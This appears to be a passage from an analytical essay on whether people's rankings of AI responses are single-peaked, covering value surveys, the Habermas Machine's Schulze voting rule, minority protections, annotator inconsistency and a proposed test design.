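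In every country the scores formed a single hump centred near "balanced", although many people were clearly to one side or the other on each dimension. This hump doesn't show that preferences are single-peaked, with most people's favourites near the middle of a shared axis. Because the scores are averages, it doesn't even show that most people chose balanced responses. Suppose that participants each see seven prompts on one dimension and toss a coin to choose between two opposed responses to each prompt. About 55 per cent of them will choose one side three times and the other four times, for a score of 0.43 or 0.57. The scores will form a hump around 0.5 although nobody has chosen a balanced response.

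A hump in people's choices on a single prompt wouldn't settle whether their preferences are single-peaked. Suppose five people rank a traditional response T, a balanced response B and a secular response S as TSB, STB, BTS, BTS and BST. Three favour B and one favours each side, so their first choices form a hump. But each response comes last for somebody, so none of them can be the middle of an axis that fits all five rankings. Conversely, if half of a population ranks the responses TBS and the other half SBT, everyone's preferences are single-peaked on the axis from T through B to S, but their first choices form two humps, at T and S.

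Complete rankings can also produce misleading humps. In simulations for *Efficient Elicitation of Collective Disagreements*, the ranks voters gave to most alternatives formed a single hump both when preferences were single-peaked and under the Luce model, which has no axis.

Such a survey would be much more informative if researchers also asked participants which of the three prepared responses to each prompt they like least. The order of these responses on the intended axis is known in advance, so anyone who named the balanced response would have preferences that don't fit the axis. Researchers would have to leave the default answer out of this question because it has no agreed place on the axis.

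### When all the responses are alike

The participants in this survey could express disagreement because the researchers wrote responses that reflected different values. Developers usually sample several responses from a model instead, and these tend to be similar. Zhang and colleagues gave the survey's prompts to 21 language models and found that nearly all the English answers leaned towards secular values and individual autonomy. Only 41 per cent of people scored at least as high as the lowest model scores on both dimensions. On average, a sample of four responses from one model included a traditional one 15 per cent of the time and one that emphasised security 30 per cent of the time.

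Annotators can't reveal a disagreement about values if every response reflects the same values. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a user writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would like an answer that affirms their faith, and others a secular one. If all four sampled answers are secular, both groups might rank them by length or warmth, and one axis might fit everyone's rankings. Adding a religious answer could show that no axis fits them all.

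The paper also tested how much this matters for training. A GPT-4o judge labelled responses according to a chosen value, and Llama models were then trained on the labels using several methods. When the responses were ordinary samples, including PRISM's responses from 21 models, training hardly increased how often the models expressed the chosen value. When a single model was instead told to write all four responses together and make them represent diverse values, the fine-tuned models beat the originals in roughly 70 to 90 per cent of comparisons. The same judge labelled the data in each case, so the difference must come from the responses.

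Community Alignment uses this method for its responses. The instruction makes disagreement easier to see, but it doesn't require the responses' values to lie on a line. Four responses that differ in religion, politics and attitudes to risk could easily produce a set of rankings that isn't single-peaked on any one axis. A test of single-peakedness therefore covers preferences over a particular kind of response set, and the result could change if the developer sampled responses differently.

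### The Habermas Machine

The Habermas Machine is a Google DeepMind system that tries to write a statement that people with different political views can all endorse. Its name refers to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that rational discussion under ideal conditions leads to agreement. A round of the experiment takes about 15 minutes:

1. Each member of a group, usually of five people, writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
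2. A language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and a voting rule selects a winner from the predicted rankings. Repeating this process produces four statements.
3. The members rank the four statements themselves, and the same voting rule selects one.
4. The members criticise the selected statement, and the machine uses their criticisms to write four revised statements, which they also rank.
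5. The members choose between the original winner and the revised one.

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. Participants preferred the machine's statement to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time. In the three main sets of experiments, 349 groups completed 1,047 rounds, and participants favoured the revised statement in between 64 and 68 per cent of final choices. Group members also moved towards a common position, with the gap between the shares on each side of an issue widening by about eight percentage points on average. In a separate experiment, groups whose members only read each other's opinions showed no such change.

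The voting rule is the Schulze rule, which can select a winner even when majorities form a cycle. It compares chains of majority victories, where a chain's strength is the number of votes for the winner in its narrowest victory. One statement ranks above another if its strongest chain to the other is stronger than the strongest chain back. In the earlier example with 23 voters, A beat B with 12 votes, B beat C with 13 and C beat A with 15. B's chain to A runs through C and has a strength of 13, while A's direct victory over B has a strength of 12, so B ranks above A. B also beat C with 13 votes, while C's chain back through A has a strength of 12, so B ranks above C as well and wins.

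The machine's designers wanted a rule that very similar statements can't distort by splitting the vote. But the Schulze rule selects the Condorcet winner if there is one, so its chains matter only when no statement beats all the others. That would happen in about 14 per cent of cases if five people ranked four statements at random. Tessler and colleagues report how strongly people endorsed the winning statements but not how often the rankings produced a cycle.

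### Majorities and common ground

In *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026) object that the Schulze rule is majoritarian, since it can override a large minority in favour of a slight majority. They propose the proportional veto core, a condition that lets groups of voters block statements. A group can block a statement if its members all prefer enough of the same alternatives to it, and larger groups need fewer such alternatives. With five voters and four statements, two voters can block a statement if they both rank it last, and three can block it if they all prefer the same two others.

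Suppose three members of a five-person group rank four statements in the order A, B, C, D, from best to worst, and the other two rank them in reverse. The Schulze rule selects A, which beats every other statement by three votes to two, although two people rank it last. Under the proposed condition, those two can block A and the other three can block both C and D, which leaves only B.

These rankings are single-peaked on the axis ABCD. Single-peakedness would guarantee the machine's elections a clear majority winner, but it would not answer this objection, because the median voter's favourite can be at one end of the axis if a majority of voters have their favourites there.

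Tessler and colleagues checked whether the machine neglects minorities. They represented opinions and statements as points in a numerical space and estimated how much each side's opinions contributed to the statements. Minorities made up 29 per cent of a group on average, and their opinions had a weight of 0.29 in the initial statements and 0.36 after the criticisms. Chooi and colleagues reply that this is an average over many groups, whereas a minority needs a guarantee in each one. Their experiments show that the Schulze rule can select statements far outside the core, but ChatGPT generated both the statements and the preferences, so we don't know how often this happens with real groups.

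In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, some of the machine's designers (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) later noted that developers could replace the voting rule with one that gives minorities more influence, without changing the rest of the system.

### Rankings that nobody seems to have tested

The Habermas Machine data are public and in the right form to test for single-peakedness. In the version with a representative sample of 200 people, every group discussed the same nine questions, and *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) confirms that the members ranked all four statements in each set. Nobody appears to have published a test of these rankings for single-peakedness or any other restriction. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) reuses data from this version to compare ways of choosing representative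 opinions, but it treats the data as approval votes, which can't form a cycle.

With two sets of rankings per round, the 1,047 rounds should provide about 2,100 profiles. If people ranked the statements at random, roughly 100 of these would be single-peaked. A much larger number would be good evidence that the rankings have some structure, though not necessarily an axis.

The statements would limit what such a test could show, because each of the four has already won a simulated election designed to find one the whole group would like. They are probably more alike than four ordinary responses, so people may rank them partly by small differences in wording or by length, which Tessler and colleagues found to affect the rankings. Because the groups ranked different statements before and after their criticisms, the data also can't easily show whether discussion brings people closer to a shared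 axis, as it seemed to do in several deliberative polls.

*HABERMOLT* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer platform where AI agents write opinions and rank statements on behalf of their users. The platform also selects statements with the Schulze rule. Its rankings are poor evidence about people's preferences, because agents acting on their own often write very similar opinions. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. The platform also inserts each new statement in the middle of every existing ranking until the agents reconsider. If there were already two statements, the new one would go between them in every ranking, and the profile would be single-peaked whatever the users thought.

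### Accepting more than one response

Forcing people to choose one winner can hide how many responses they would have been happy with. Chua and colleagues studied this with 20 participants from several Malaysian ethnic groups and 107 prompts drawn from topics in local online discussions. In one example, a user asks when Malaysia became independent. An acceptable answer can be either 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia.

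Three people judged the three responses to each prompt. On 85 of the 107 prompts (79 per cent), at least two responses were acceptable to a majority. A method that kept only the most accepted response would discard the others. The paper interprets this as evidence that people judge responses from several valid cultural perspectives, which a single reward target conceals.

The 79 per cent figure provides little support for that interpretation, because independent random judgements would produce almost the same figure. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses, or 65 per cent. If each judgement independently had a 65 per cent chance of acceptance, at least two of three people would accept a given response 72 per cent of the time, and two or more responses would reach that level on about 80 per cent of prompts. The participants' written reasons are better evidence, since some of them defend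 a discarded response on coherent local or practical grounds.

Like other dichotomous preferences, these judgements can't form a majority cycle, but there may be no axis that fits them. Someone who accepts A and C but rejects B must rank B last, so no axis fits if each of the three participants rejects a different response and accepts the other two. In that pattern, all three responses have majority support. The study's totals imply that all three had majority support for 41 prompts, so at most 41 could have the pattern, and for many of those the participants may have accepted every response.

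Even so, finding the pattern rarely or never would tell us almost nothing, because independent judgements with the same acceptance rate would produce it on only about two of the 107 prompts. The researchers had intended the three responses to express agreement, disagreement and a balanced view, which would have supplied an axis to test, but the models that wrote them didn't always comply.

### Labels that change

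All these tests assume that people have preferences to report. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that annotators often don't, especially on questions about values, and that researchers should check whether they do before deciding how to aggregate the answers. The paper draws on decades of survey research in which people gave opinions on subjects they had never considered, or changed their answers when the wording changed.

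PRISM reports 683 cases in which one person scored two nearly identical exchanges. In 20 per cent of these, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One participant scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Such changes don't necessarily alter a ranking, because someone who scores a response 87 one day and 54 another may prefer it to the same alternatives both times. A score can also depend on which other responses are on the screen.

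Their most striking result comes from PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. The more consistent half rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, so the inconsistency doesn't look like random error that cancels out. Part of this difference may come from the scale, though, because people who rate nearly everything close to 100 have little room to be inconsistent. Removing annotators at random would also reverse some close verdicts. Because the annotators rated prompts, we can't infer how many rankings of responses would change.

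*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides more direct evidence about comparisons of responses. Ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response 68 per cent of the time. The figure was 74 per cent where they had first called it much better and 59 per cent where they had called it slightly better. If each answer independently matches a person's settled preference with probability q, two answers agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Agreement of 68 per cent means that q is 0.8, so one answer in five departs from the person's settled preference. This is a rough estimate from a small sample, and the responses differed mainly in whether the model had used personal information about the participant.

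People's preferences can also depend on whether they rate responses or compare them directly. *Peering Through Preferences* found that preferences inferred from ratings disagreed with those from direct comparisons 60 per cent of the time. In some cases, people gave denser responses higher ratings but preferred the more accurate response in direct comparisons. Researchers who looked for an axis in each kind of data might therefore find that density fits the ratings and accuracy fits the comparisons.

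### Why noise breaks an exact fit

Suppose that everyone's true preferences are single-peaked on the same axis, but each annotator has a one in five chance of submitting a random ranking instead. This assumes less error than getting one in five comparisons wrong, because even a ranking of four responses contains six comparisons. With four responses, a third of random rankings fit the axis, so the chance that an annotator's ranking fits is 0.8 + 0.2 × 1/3, or about 87 per cent. The table shows the chance that every annotator's ranking fits.

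| Annotators | 4 responses | 9 responses |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 49% | 33% |
| 10 | 24% | 11% |
| 25 | 3% | 0.4% |

A large panel will therefore almost never pass an exact test, even if an axis explains nearly all its members' preferences. Small errors are often enough to make it fail. If an annotator's favourite out of nine responses is at one end of the axis, only one single-peaked ranking starts with that favourite. There are eight ways to swap two neighbours in this ranking, and all except swapping the top two make it no longer single-peaked.

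Random rankings affect the majority relation much less. They split evenly on each pair on average, so they reduce the expected majority margins by a fifth but don't reverse them. As the panel grows, an exact fit becomes almost impossible, but the majority ranking becomes more likely to be correct. Errors that lean in one direction, as they may in PluriHarms, would not cancel out.

### A direct test

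Nobody appears to have published a direct test of whether people's rankings of AI outputs are single-peaked. The closest study is *Beyond Arrow*, which treats metrics as the voters. The Habermas Machine data would allow a first test without new labelling. If the members of every five-person group had single-peaked preferences and a fifth of the rankings were random, at least 49 per cent of the profiles would still be single-peaked, compared with the 4.7 per cent expected by chance.

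A purpose-built study could use 51 judges, each ranking the same 40 sets of five responses. This would produce 2,040 rankings, far fewer than the 233,319 comparisons in Community Alignment. The judges should resemble the people who will use the model. Researchers should ask them which responses they would prefer to receive, without detailed instructions that could create artificial agreement. The judges should rank some of the sets again a few days later so that researchers can estimate how much of the misfit is noise.

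Half of the sets should contain ordinary samples from a model. In the other half, the responses should differ mainly in one quality, such as length or caution, and the researchers should publish the intended order before anyone ranks them. Comparing the two halves would show whether an axis fits the rankings only when the researchers have built one into the responses. In both halves, the judges should see the responses in random order and rank them freely.

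The researchers could measure distance by the share of judges whose rankings fit a common axis. If they choose the best of the 60 possible axes and then count how many of the same judges it fits, the result will be too high. They should choose the axis using 26 of the judges, count how many of the other 25 it fits, and average the result over many random divisions. If they have published an axis in advance, they can test it on all 51. Random rankings would fit any given axis 13 per cent of the time. If everyone had single-peaked preferences but a fifth of the rankings were random, about 83 per cent would fit. The average number of neighbour swaps needed to make a ranking fit would help distinguish small slips from preferences of a different shape.

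A baseline of random rankings is too easy to beat when judges mostly agree. The researchers should also simulate panels from the Luce model, adjusted so that two simulated judges disagree on as many pairs, on average, as two real judges. The real rankings would be evidence of an axis only if they fit one better than the simulated rankings do.

The same rankings would show how often majorities form a cycle and how often the Condorcet winner has the highest Borda score. If real judges' rankings of ordinary samples fit an axis no better than simulated judges' rankings do, a developer should not assume an axis for such responses, even if none of the 20 sets produces a cycle.
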